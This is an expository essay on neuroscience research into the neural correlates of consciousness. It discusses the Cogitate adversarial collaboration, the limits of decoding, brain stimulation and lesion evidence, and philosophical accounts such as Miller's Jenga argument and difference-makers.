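Classifiers using recordings from electrodes inside the brain distinguished faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy from activity at the back of the brain, for about as long as the picture lasted. Accuracy in the prefrontal cortex reached about 70 per cent, and only between about 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared. The classifiers were trained on trials where faces and objects were irrelevant to the task and could still distinguish them on trials where they were relevant, so the task alone does not explain the result.

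Classifiers could also decode whether a face was turned left, right or forward from posterior activity, but not from the prefrontal electrodes. With MEG, decoding from the prefrontal cortex was 35 per cent accurate, when chance was 33, and the signal may have leaked from regions further back. People could presumably see which way a face was turned, so if the workspace broadcasts everything they experience, prefrontal activity should have carried some trace of the orientation.

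The biggest problem for workspace theory is the missing burst of prefrontal activity when a stimulus disappears. When a blank screen replaces a face, the experience changes, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the stimulus appeared and one when it disappeared. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 article, argues that insensitive recordings cannot explain the failure, because prefrontal sites responded strongly when the same stimuli appeared. Those responses show that the electrodes were working, but a face's disappearance might involve fewer neurons than its appearance, or different ones, which the electrodes could have missed.

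Integrated information theory passed the duration test, but the standard was lenient because evidence from any one feature, such as category, was enough. Only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes stayed active for as long as the stimulus was present, and these included just 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, even when the face was shown for longer.

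The lack of lasting synchrony is more serious for this theory, which holds that the connections within a network help determine what a person experiences. The researchers found only early, brief synchrony at low frequencies, and the ordinary response to the stimulus explained most of it. However, only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex for the same analysis. MEG recordings came from more people and also showed no lasting synchrony, but MEG separates nearby visual areas less well than electrodes do.

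### Disagreements about the results

The consortium declined to name a winner, and both sides claimed support. In *GNW theoretical framework*, a published reply, workspace theorists count the prefrontal response to a new stimulus as a success and say it fell within the predicted window of 200 to 800 milliseconds. The preregistered window was 300 to 500 milliseconds.

Supporters of integrated information theory concluded that posterior areas are sufficient for consciousness and that the prefrontal cortex is unnecessary. The experiment cannot establish this, because the prefrontal cortex responded when stimuli appeared and nobody showed that people would have had the same experience without that response. A response that lasts half a second might still be needed to start a longer experience.

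Workspace theorists have also changed what they expect. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes new experiments on monkeys and mice. It says workspace theory makes no strong prediction about the end of a stimulus in these experiments, because it is unclear whether the animals keep consciously seeing the stimulus until it ends. The worry is reasonable, but it also protects the theory from the test it failed in people. To make the theory testable again, its supporters would need to say in advance when an experience ends.

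Another objection is that the whole experiment tracked how the brain processes stimuli, not consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they wanted to challenge two theories, not to find the neural correlates. This reply works for the predictions that failed. If people clearly saw which way a face was turned and the prefrontal cortex did not represent it, then the prefrontal cortex does not have to represent the direction for people to see it. The reply works less well for the predictions that succeeded, because an unconscious record of the stimulus would also produce lasting activity at the back of the brain.

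### What a classifier can read and what the brain uses

Even a perfect classifier shows only that a pattern contains information, not that the brain uses it or that the person experiences it. In the Cogitate experiment, the classifier for the back of the brain combined data from 583 electrodes in 29 patients. No single brain contains that combined pattern, so no brain area could have used it. Vishne and colleagues also pooled data across patients, but they found high, lasting classification accuracy in most individual patients with electrodes in visual areas.

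Successful decoding does not mean that the content is conscious. Block (2024) notes in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* that researchers can decode both conscious and unconscious contents from posterior visual areas, even in anaesthetised animals. Hesse and Tsao's decoder could also identify the suppressed image in binocular rivalry. In another experiment Block describes, researchers showed ten pictures per second and decoded them from the prefrontal cortex, but accepted that some may have been perceived unconsciously.

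Failing to decode something from the prefrontal cortex is just as hard to interpret, because neurons there may only point to the visual areas that hold the details. Block suggests that the prefrontal cortex might represent general contents, such as "red" or "rectangle", and use pointers for the exact shade or shape. This would explain why Cogitate's classifiers could decode category there but hardly any orientation.

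But the pattern also fits Block's view that prefrontal decoding mostly reflects thoughts. People looking for a particular face have more reason to register that something is a face than to think about which way it is turned. Ferrante and colleagues accept that they cannot entirely rule out some leftover effect of the task on category, even in blocks where faces did not matter. The prefrontal prediction did worst on orientation, which did not have this problem.

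Experimenters can check whether people answer more slowly or less accurately on trials where the pattern is weaker. If people do, that is some evidence that the brain uses the pattern, though the pattern and the behaviour could both depend on something else, such as alertness.

### Matching the structure of experience

Decoding tests only whether two neural patterns differ, whereas structural approaches also test whether the size of that difference matches how different the experiences are. If red looks more like orange than like green, the neural state for red should be closer to the one for orange than to the one for green. Researchers often define the difference between two patterns as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between them across electrodes. Identical patterns have a difference of 0, and unrelated ones about 1.

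Here are invented results for two regions:

| Colours | How different they look, out of 10 | Difference in region A | Difference in region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Orange and green | 7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Red and green | 9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A classifier might identify all three colours from either region, but only region A has the structure of the experience. This makes A a better candidate for the basis of colour experience. It also begins to address why certain activity goes with seeing red and not green, which a contrast between seen and unseen colours cannot do. For a similar reason, Lepauvre and Melloni want the field to stop relying solely on the contrastive method. They think the field has collected a lot of data on where and when correlates occur but has made almost no progress in explaining what experiences are like.

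Vishne and colleagues analyzed responses to 60 pictures that five patients saw at least twice. In the ventral temporal cortex, the differences between responses to different pictures stayed much the same throughout each viewing and from one viewing to the next. This held even after the researchers removed differences between categories, so activity in the region distinguished individual pictures. Prefrontal patterns for individual pictures were weaker and did not last.

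The researchers suggest that there is a stable "experience subspace". In the example with two electrodes, the overall strength of activity fell, but the difference between the electrodes kept its sign. Experience might depend only on features like that difference, which would explain why a picture does not seem to fade as the response to it shrinks. The proposal is attractive, but the researchers compared only neural states and assumed that the experience stayed the same. They never asked patients how similar the pictures looked.

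A region can also match the structure of experience simply because it matches the structure of the stimuli, since physically similar photographs usually look similar. A better test would use stimuli whose physical similarity differs from how similar they look. Violet and red light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but violet looks more like red than green does. A region that follows experience should have similar patterns for violet and red, while one that follows wavelength should not. Even a region that passed this test might have the same structure when people did not see the colours, and experimenters would have to go back to unseen stimuli to find out.

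### Holding the experience fixed

In the "exclusionary" approach, which dates from 2023, experimenters keep a clear experience the same while changing other things, such as the task, the report or the person's attention. They then discard any activity that comes and goes with these changes. This reverses the usual contrast, in which experimenters change the experience and look for activity that changes with it. The approach is attractive because people's reports are most trustworthy when they see something clearly and least trustworthy near the threshold.

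Several experiments already fit this description. The P3b disappears when people see a picture but have no reason to report it, so it is a natural signal to exclude. In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) planned a similar step for Cogitate, ruling out areas whose activity reflects the task before treating any others as candidates.

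Exclusion has the same weaknesses as removing the report. If an experience has a different correlate in each of two tasks, an experimenter would discard both. The experimenter would also keep any prerequisites and consequences that accompany every clear experience. Finally, changing the task or attention may alter the experience itself.

### If there is no stream

These comparisons are easier if waking experience has no gaps. William James wrote in 1890 that consciousness "is nothing jointed; it flows", and *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape* still lists continuity among the basic features of consciousness. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts argue that this assumption has led the field into its present impasse. They propose that although life happens in real time, experience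 may be "composed in ragtime", with an irregular, offbeat rhythm. Both took part in the Cogitate experiment, and Pitts had earlier relied on the assumption that people experience visible stimuli even when those stimuli do not matter to them.

If they are right, researchers cannot infer how long anyone experiences a face from how long it stays on the screen. Lasting activity at the back of the brain might carry information that a person could experience at any moment but usually does not. A short prefrontal response would no longer be too short to match the experience. The missing response to the blank screen would also be weaker evidence against workspace theory, since people might not experience the blank screen as a separate event.

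Contrastive experiments would be harder to interpret too, because researchers usually align their recordings to the moment a stimulus appears and then average across trials. Suppose an experience produces a signal of 5 microvolts for 100 milliseconds, starting at a random point in a half-second window. At most times, only about a fifth of the trials would contain the signal, so the average would be about 1 microvolt, and a real correlate could look like a weak, drawn-out response. Reports would also be harder to interpret if the question "did you see a face?" sometimes led people to compose an experience they would not otherwise have had.

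No-report experiments are affected most if people do not experience everything in plain view. Participants may not have experienced some of the faces they did not have to report, in which case the missing P3b would no longer show that experience can occur without it.

Block notes that some researchers already take seriously the possibility that a person who stares at a picture is conscious of it for only a few hundred milliseconds, because the prefrontal response lasts only that long. This idea contradicts how experience seems to most people, and accepting it would mean letting decoding overrule their reports, which the same theories had treated as the gold standard. Independent evidence would have to come from people, who might, for example, miss changes in a picture when their experience was not being updated. But failing to notice a change is not the same as failing to experience it. Block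 thinks that people in such experiments may see what changed without applying the right concept to it.

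## What stimulation and lesions add to correlation

Suppose an experimenter removes every confound. The stimulus is the same on seen and unseen trials, people perform equally well on both, nobody has to report anything, and every trial is classified correctly. Some neural activity, N, occurs on every trial in which people have an experience, E, and on no others. The experimenter still knows only that N and E occur together. N could be a prerequisite that always leads to E, or a consequence that always follows it.

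Neural activity that correlates with consciousness could also be a side effect. *Causal Considerations in Experimental Studies on Consciousness* (Paulewicz and Wierzchoń, 2015) lists five kinds of activity that researchers can mistake for the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC): its causes, its effects, other effects of its causes, independent causes of the report, and the effects of those independent causes. For example, if a burst of alertness helps someone see a face and also widens their pupils, the cells that control the pupils will be more active when the person sees the face, even though those cells play no part in seeing it.

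### Correlation, cause and constitution

If neural activity N correlates with an experience E, the two occur together. If N causes E, it brings E about, so changing N would change E. If N constitutes E, E consists wholly or partly of N. An announcer can cause a stadium wave by asking for one, but the wave consists of spectators standing up and sitting down. Paulewicz and Wierzchoń call causal relations between events "horizontal" and the relation between an experience and its own neural basis "vertical", and they point out that the vertical relation need not be causal.

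Experimenters can test for causes by intervening, but the same intervention can give the same result for a cause and a constituent. There is no wave if the announcer stays silent, and none if the spectators stay in their seats. Imagine a simple chain in the brain, in which a prerequisite activates the NCC proper, which in turn activates a consequence:

| Process | Silence it while a face is shown | Stimulate it with no face shown | Stimulate it with the other two silenced |
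|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | No face seen | Face seen | No face seen |
| NCC proper | No face seen | Face seen | Face seen |
| Consequence | Face seen | No face seen | No face seen |

Unlike recording, the first two interventions separate the consequence from the prerequisite and the NCC proper, provided the consequence sends no signals back. They do not separate the prerequisite from the NCC proper. That requires the intervention in the last column, but nobody can yet silence and stimulate selected activity that precisely in a human brain.

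### Stimulating the visual cortex

Surgeons sometimes pass a current through electrodes in the brains of awake patients to map what each area does. *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* (Raccah, Block and Fox, 2021) reviews what these patients report experiencing. Stimulating the occipital lobe can make them see flashes, shapes and colours, and stimulating face-selective parts of the fusiform gyrus changes how faces look to them. Patients almost never report anything when the doctor only pretends to switch on the current, so suggestion does not explain the effects.

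This is good evidence that activity in these areas can cause visual experiences, but it does not show that the activity is sufficient for them. The current may spread through the surrounding tissue, and the neurons it activates send signals to other areas. Raccah and colleagues note that little is known about how far either effect reaches, or even whether the current mainly excites or inhibits neurons. The rest of the brain is also still working and may contribute to the experience. Pressing on a closed eye can also produce a spot of light, but hardly anyone concludes from this that the experience is located in the retina.

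The number of neurons stimulated is a poor measure of the correlate's size. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, discusses experiments in which stimulating perhaps a few hundred neurons in the motion area MT biased a monkey's judgement of which way something was moving. Those neurons may have decided a close competition between much larger groups of neurons.

### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

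Raccah and colleagues describe a study of 1,537 electrode sites across the cortex in 67 patients. Stimulation produced a noticeable effect at up to about 67 per cent of sites in areas devoted to a single sense or to movement. The rate was lowest at the very front of the prefrontal cortex, where stimulation almost never changed what patients experienced.

Other prefrontal areas gave more varied results. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, had an effect at 17 per cent of 172 sites in 22 patients. Patients reported smells, tastes, bodily sensations and emotions, but no visual changes. Stimulating part of the cingulate cortex, on the brain's inner surface, made two patients feel strongly that they had to push through some coming challenge, and one compared the feeling to driving into a storm.

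The lateral prefrontal cortex matters most for the dispute because workspace and higher-order theorists give it a central role in seeing. Raccah and colleagues found only a handful of reports of effects from stimulating it. Some patients had thoughts without imagery, and two had elaborate visual hallucinations. Another said the doctor's face kept turning into other faces, but this patient had also seen similar faces while looking at the doctor's coat, so it is unclear whether the current distorted what the patient saw or added a hallucination.

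Raccah and colleagues argue that prefrontal theories, which hold that the prefrontal cortex represents, indexes or broadcasts what a person currently sees, predict that disturbing it should alter the current scene, not leave that scene unchanged or add unrelated images. They conclude that the prefrontal cortex has no general role in conscious experience, although some of its areas may support emotional experience. They also acknowledge that most theorists had never said what stimulation should do.

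Workspace theorists drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. Naccache, Changeux, Panagiotaropoulos and Dehaene claim in the title of a 2021 commentary that stimulation "suggests an essential role for prefrontal cortex in conscious processing" (listed in Unicog's *Selected publications of Lionel Naccache*). In *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021) describe consciousness as the product of widespread, highly integrated activity in the cortex and thalamus. On that view, disturbing one small patch might change very little.

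The arrangement of neurons could also explain the missing effects. Suppose neurons that prefer faces and neurons that prefer houses are mixed in a patch of prefrontal cortex, and the brain uses the difference between the two groups' firing rates. When someone looks at a face, the groups might fire 30 and 10 times a second. A current that adds 20 to both raises them to 50 and 30, so the difference is still 20. The same current would produce a more coherent signal in visual areas, where neighbouring neurons often have similar preferences.

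So the missing effects are weak evidence against a prefrontal contribution in general. They count more against the view that a local disturbance of the lateral prefrontal cortex would disrupt seeing. A fairer test would be to stimulate this area while patients judge faint or ambiguous pictures, since a patient in a hospital bed could easily overlook a slight change in how the room looks.

Paulewicz and Wierzchoń describe an experiment by Rounis and colleagues (2010), who applied magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. People then rated stimuli as less visible, although they detected them just as well. The pulses may have changed the experience or only how people judged it. The finding is also disputed. In 2017, Bor and colleagues found no effect of similar stimulation on how well people's ratings tracked their accuracy.

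### Damage to the brain

Lesions can test whether activity is necessary. According to Raccah and colleagues, a century of neurosurgery shows that surgeons can remove areas of the prefrontal cortex with little apparent change in the patient's experience, whereas damage to sensory areas causes striking and specific losses. This counts against any theory that treats those prefrontal areas as necessary for seeing.

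In 2009, Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues tested patients with prefrontal damage on masked digits and found that the patients needed a longer gap between digit and mask before they reported seeing the digit. The damage affected their reports more than their ability to identify the digits. This would be expected if the prefrontal cortex contributes to awareness, but the patients could also have become more cautious about saying "seen".

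Patients' brains also rewire themselves, over days or weeks according to Miller, so other tissue may have taken over the missing part's functions by the time researchers test them.

Temporary inactivation avoids most of that delay. *Inactivation of Prefrontal Cortex Delays Emergence From Sevoflurane Anesthesia* reports that animals took longer to wake when researchers silenced their prefrontal cortex, but not when they silenced their parietal cortex. This is evidence that the prefrontal cortex helps wake the brain, but it does not show that prefrontal activity is part of any particular experience, because being awake is a background condition for all experiences.

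### Waking the brain from below

Redinbaugh and colleagues (2020) woke anaesthetised monkeys by stimulating the central lateral thalamus, one of the intralaminar nuclei. When stimulated at 50 pulses per second, the animals opened their eyes and moved while still receiving the anaesthetic. Activity in their cortex also became more like that of an awake brain.

The experiment shows that the thalamus can cause arousal, which recordings alone could not establish. But the cortex also changed, so the thalamus may have restored consciousness by switching the cortex back on. The monkeys could not say whether they experienced anything, and opening the eyes is a sign of wakefulness rather than of any specific content. *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation* (Pantis, Togo and colleagues, 2026) reports on stimulation of the middle of the thalamus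 in people, examining both what patients experienced and how the thalamus influenced other areas. Measuring both helps show where the effects of the current spread.

*When does consciousness arise?* recounts how Moruzzi and Magoun stimulated cats' reticular formation, part of the brainstem's arousal system, and saw cortical activity shift to a waking pattern. Damage to this system produced coma. Most researchers have taken such results to mean that the brainstem activates the cortex, which then supports experience.

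### Why stimulating the cortex rarely hurts

Marshall Devor, a pain researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks that at least one kind of experience, pain, arises in the brainstem. Devor's *Pain, cortex, and consciousness* (2007) observes that painful stimuli activate the cortex, but electrically stimulating the same areas does not cause pain, and neither do widespread epileptic seizures. Lesions of the cortex do not abolish pain either. Devor's *Where is pain in the brain?* adds that people still feel pain after losing the primary and secondary somatosensory areas, which process touch, though the pain may become stronger or weaker.

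*Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* argues that since pain is a clear case of conscious experience, and the cortex does not seem to produce it, at least some conscious experience must be subcortical. *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience (2025)* suggests that raw consciousness began with pain, and that the cortex later supplied more complex information to a system that was already conscious. According to Omnicuris's 2026 summary of this "brainstem theory", the brainstem produces the raw unpleasantness of pain, while the cortex works out where the injury is and how bad it is.

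Cortical stimulation can evoke pain, though it rarely does. Raccah and colleagues cite cases in the cingulate cortex, and *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness* includes pain among the experiences that stimulation can evoke. The argument also has the same form and weakness as the one against the prefrontal cortex. Pain may depend on a pattern across several cortical areas that neither a single electrode nor a seizure reproduces. If so, the areas that remain after two are removed could still be enough for pain.

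Ruling out the cortex as the source of experience would not show that the brainstem produces it. Coma after brainstem damage does not show this either, because the same damage would cause coma if the brainstem only kept other regions active enough to produce experience. Children with hydranencephaly, who are born with little or no cortex, are a better test. *Scientific American's Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* describes how the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week in 2004 with several of these children and saw them giggle, although doctors often classify such children as unconscious. Their behaviour is a reason to take subcortical experience seriously, but it cannot show whether the same circuits are sufficient for pain in an adult with a cortex, whose brain developed very differently.

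### Miller's tower

Better instruments might remove many of these uncertainties. Miller asks whether even a perfect instrument, one that could harmlessly silence or activate any chosen neurons, would let researchers distinguish the constituents of an experience from its other correlates. He illustrates the difficulty with Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a wooden tower until it falls.

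Neural activity that closely correlates with an experience may be a prerequisite, a constituent or a consequence of it, and the experimenter cannot tell which. The experimenter can silence these activities one at a time for as long as the experience persists. When silencing any of the remaining activity would end the experience, what remains is minimally sufficient for it.

Suppose the experimenter removes five prerequisites and the experience persists, but it disappears when the experimenter removes the sixth. The minimally sufficient set can then be too large, because it includes the sixth prerequisite, which was needed but was not a constituent of the experience. The set can also be too small. If the experimenter removes five constituents and the experience persists because the others are enough, the remaining set leaves out activity that normally helps to make up the experience.

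The first problem depends on the conditions, C, under which the remaining activity has to be sufficient. If C includes cases in which the experimenter activates the constituents directly, the definition excludes the sixth prerequisite because it is no longer needed. Miller accepts this. His "reverse Jenga" strategy silences all the blocks and then activates them step by step until the experience returns. He thinks this could arguably identify some constituents, but he claims that no known strategy can identify all of them.

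Redundancy makes it hard to identify the constituents of an experience by stimulation. Once enough constituents are active to produce the experience, activating another changes nothing, and neither does activating neurons that were never constituents. The experimenter could try to tell them apart by testing different combinations. If any three of the four neurons A, B, C and D are enough, the smallest sufficient sets are ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD, and every one of the four neurons belongs to at least one set. A neuron whose activity was only a consequence would belong to none. In practice, the number of sets would quickly become unmanageable. If any 15 of 20 neurons were enough, there would be 15,504 sets.

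Some constituents might make no difference in any combination. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy suggested to Miller that such activity would be a difference without a difference, and so too trivial to worry about. Miller replies that scientists would still want to know whether the redundancy exists and why. This reply is reasonable for neurons that can substitute for one another, but it is much less clear what would make a neuron a constituent if its activity could never make a difference to the experience.

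Reverse Jenga has other difficulties. The constituents may work only if they are connected to other active tissue, so activating them alone might produce no experience. According to integrated information theory, neurons that are silent but able to fire also help to determine the experience, so disabling them would change it. And if the experimenter silences everything the person needs to remember and report the experience, nobody will know that it occurred.

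### Replies from mechanisms

Some philosophers of science think biologists already know how to separate the parts of a mechanism from its causes and effects. On Carl Craver's account, known as mutual manipulability, a part must be located within the whole, changing the part must change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does must change the part. The spectators count as parts of the wave because holding them down stops it and starting a wave makes them stand. The announcer doesn't count, because people can start a wave without making the announcer speak. Cheering doesn't count either if silencing it leaves the wave unchanged.

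Applied to the brain, the test would reject a prerequisite if the experimenter could produce the same experience without it. For instance, people can dream of a face with their eyes closed, so the retinal activity a face normally causes is not a constituent of the experience. But showing someone a picture changes the prerequisites as well as the experience. To exclude a prerequisite deep in the visual system, the experimenter needs a way to produce the experience without it.

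Craver's test also faces a philosophical objection, which Klein and colleagues trace to Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016). A clean experiment changes one thing and lets everything else follow from it. But nobody can change a stadium wave and then let the spectators' movements follow, because changing the wave already involves changing what they do. An intervention on the whole is therefore "fat-handed", meaning that it affects the whole and its parts at once. If experiences consist of neural activity, interventions on experiences are fat-handed too. Philosophers still disagree about how much this damages the test.

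Paulewicz and Wierzchoń avoid the vertical relation and define the NCC by its place in a causal chain, as the last stage between stimulus and response that affects the response by changing the experience. To test whether activity lies on this chain, an experimenter could hold it constant while varying the stimulus. If the stimulus then stops affecting the response, the activity probably belongs to the chain. Finding the last stage that affects the experience is harder. In one experiment they describe, magnetic stimulation of the premotor cortex changed people's confidence without changing their accuracy, which may reflect how people judge their answers more than what they saw. Paulewicz and Wierzchoń recommend varying the type of response, which would identify activity tied to one way of answering, but not a judgement that every type of answer depends on.

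### Difference makers

Klein and colleagues propose looking for "difference makers" instead of minimally sufficient correlates. Let R be the activity in some brain region and E some aspect of experience, such as colour. R is a difference maker for E if some intervention on R would change the value of E, with everything else relevant held fixed. The claim is always a comparison, for example that R being in state R₁ rather than R₂ makes the person see red rather than orange.

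They think the usual search assumes that consciousness works like a Lite-Brite, a toy with coloured pegs that fit into a light box. Each peg adds its own spot of colour regardless of the others, and a brighter bulb affects them all alike. But a single group of neurons might represent a whole face, and one change in its activity might make the face look older while another makes it look friendlier. The same activity might also have different effects when a person is dreaming, just as the same position on a radio dial picks up different stations on AM and FM.

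The framework suits the toy case of seeing red. When B is active and D is silent, switching region A on or off determines whether the person sees red, but when D is active, switching A makes no difference. Researchers can record both facts without deciding whether A is "the" correlate. They can also distinguish a switch, which turns an experience on or off, from a dial, which changes it by degrees.

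One objection is that difference makers are too easy to find, since a banana in good light makes a difference to whether someone sees yellow. Researchers could restrict the search to neural activity that constitutes the experience, but that would bring back Miller's problem. Klein and colleagues prefer to count the banana as a difference maker but rank it below better ones, because many changes to a banana don't affect its colour and a distracted person may not notice it at all. They expect activity in V4, a colour-sensitive visual area, to be much more closely related to the colour a person sees.

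Klein and colleagues also claim that most contrastive experiments already look for difference makers, but a contrast alone does not establish that a neural difference is one. For example, the P3b differed between seen and unseen stimuli in many contrasts, which did not show that changing the P3b would change the experience. Klein and colleagues accept that researchers cannot perform perfect interventions and will need to combine imperfect evidence, as economists do when they estimate the effect of raising the minimum wage.

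They plan to catalogue difference makers first and then look for a theory that explains them. Genetics offers a precedent. A single mutation can cause lung infections and infertility and, half the time, put the heart on the right side of the body. Biologists could explain this combination once they knew the mutation affects cilia, the tiny hairs on cells. A catalogue of difference makers might reveal similar connections between experiences that seem unrelated.

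The drawback is that a difference maker need not be sufficient for experience. Changing activity in V4 might make an awake person see orange instead of red, but an unresponsive patient with the same activity may not see any colour. A doctor would need to know what else has to be active, which the definition of a minimally sufficient correlate was meant to address.
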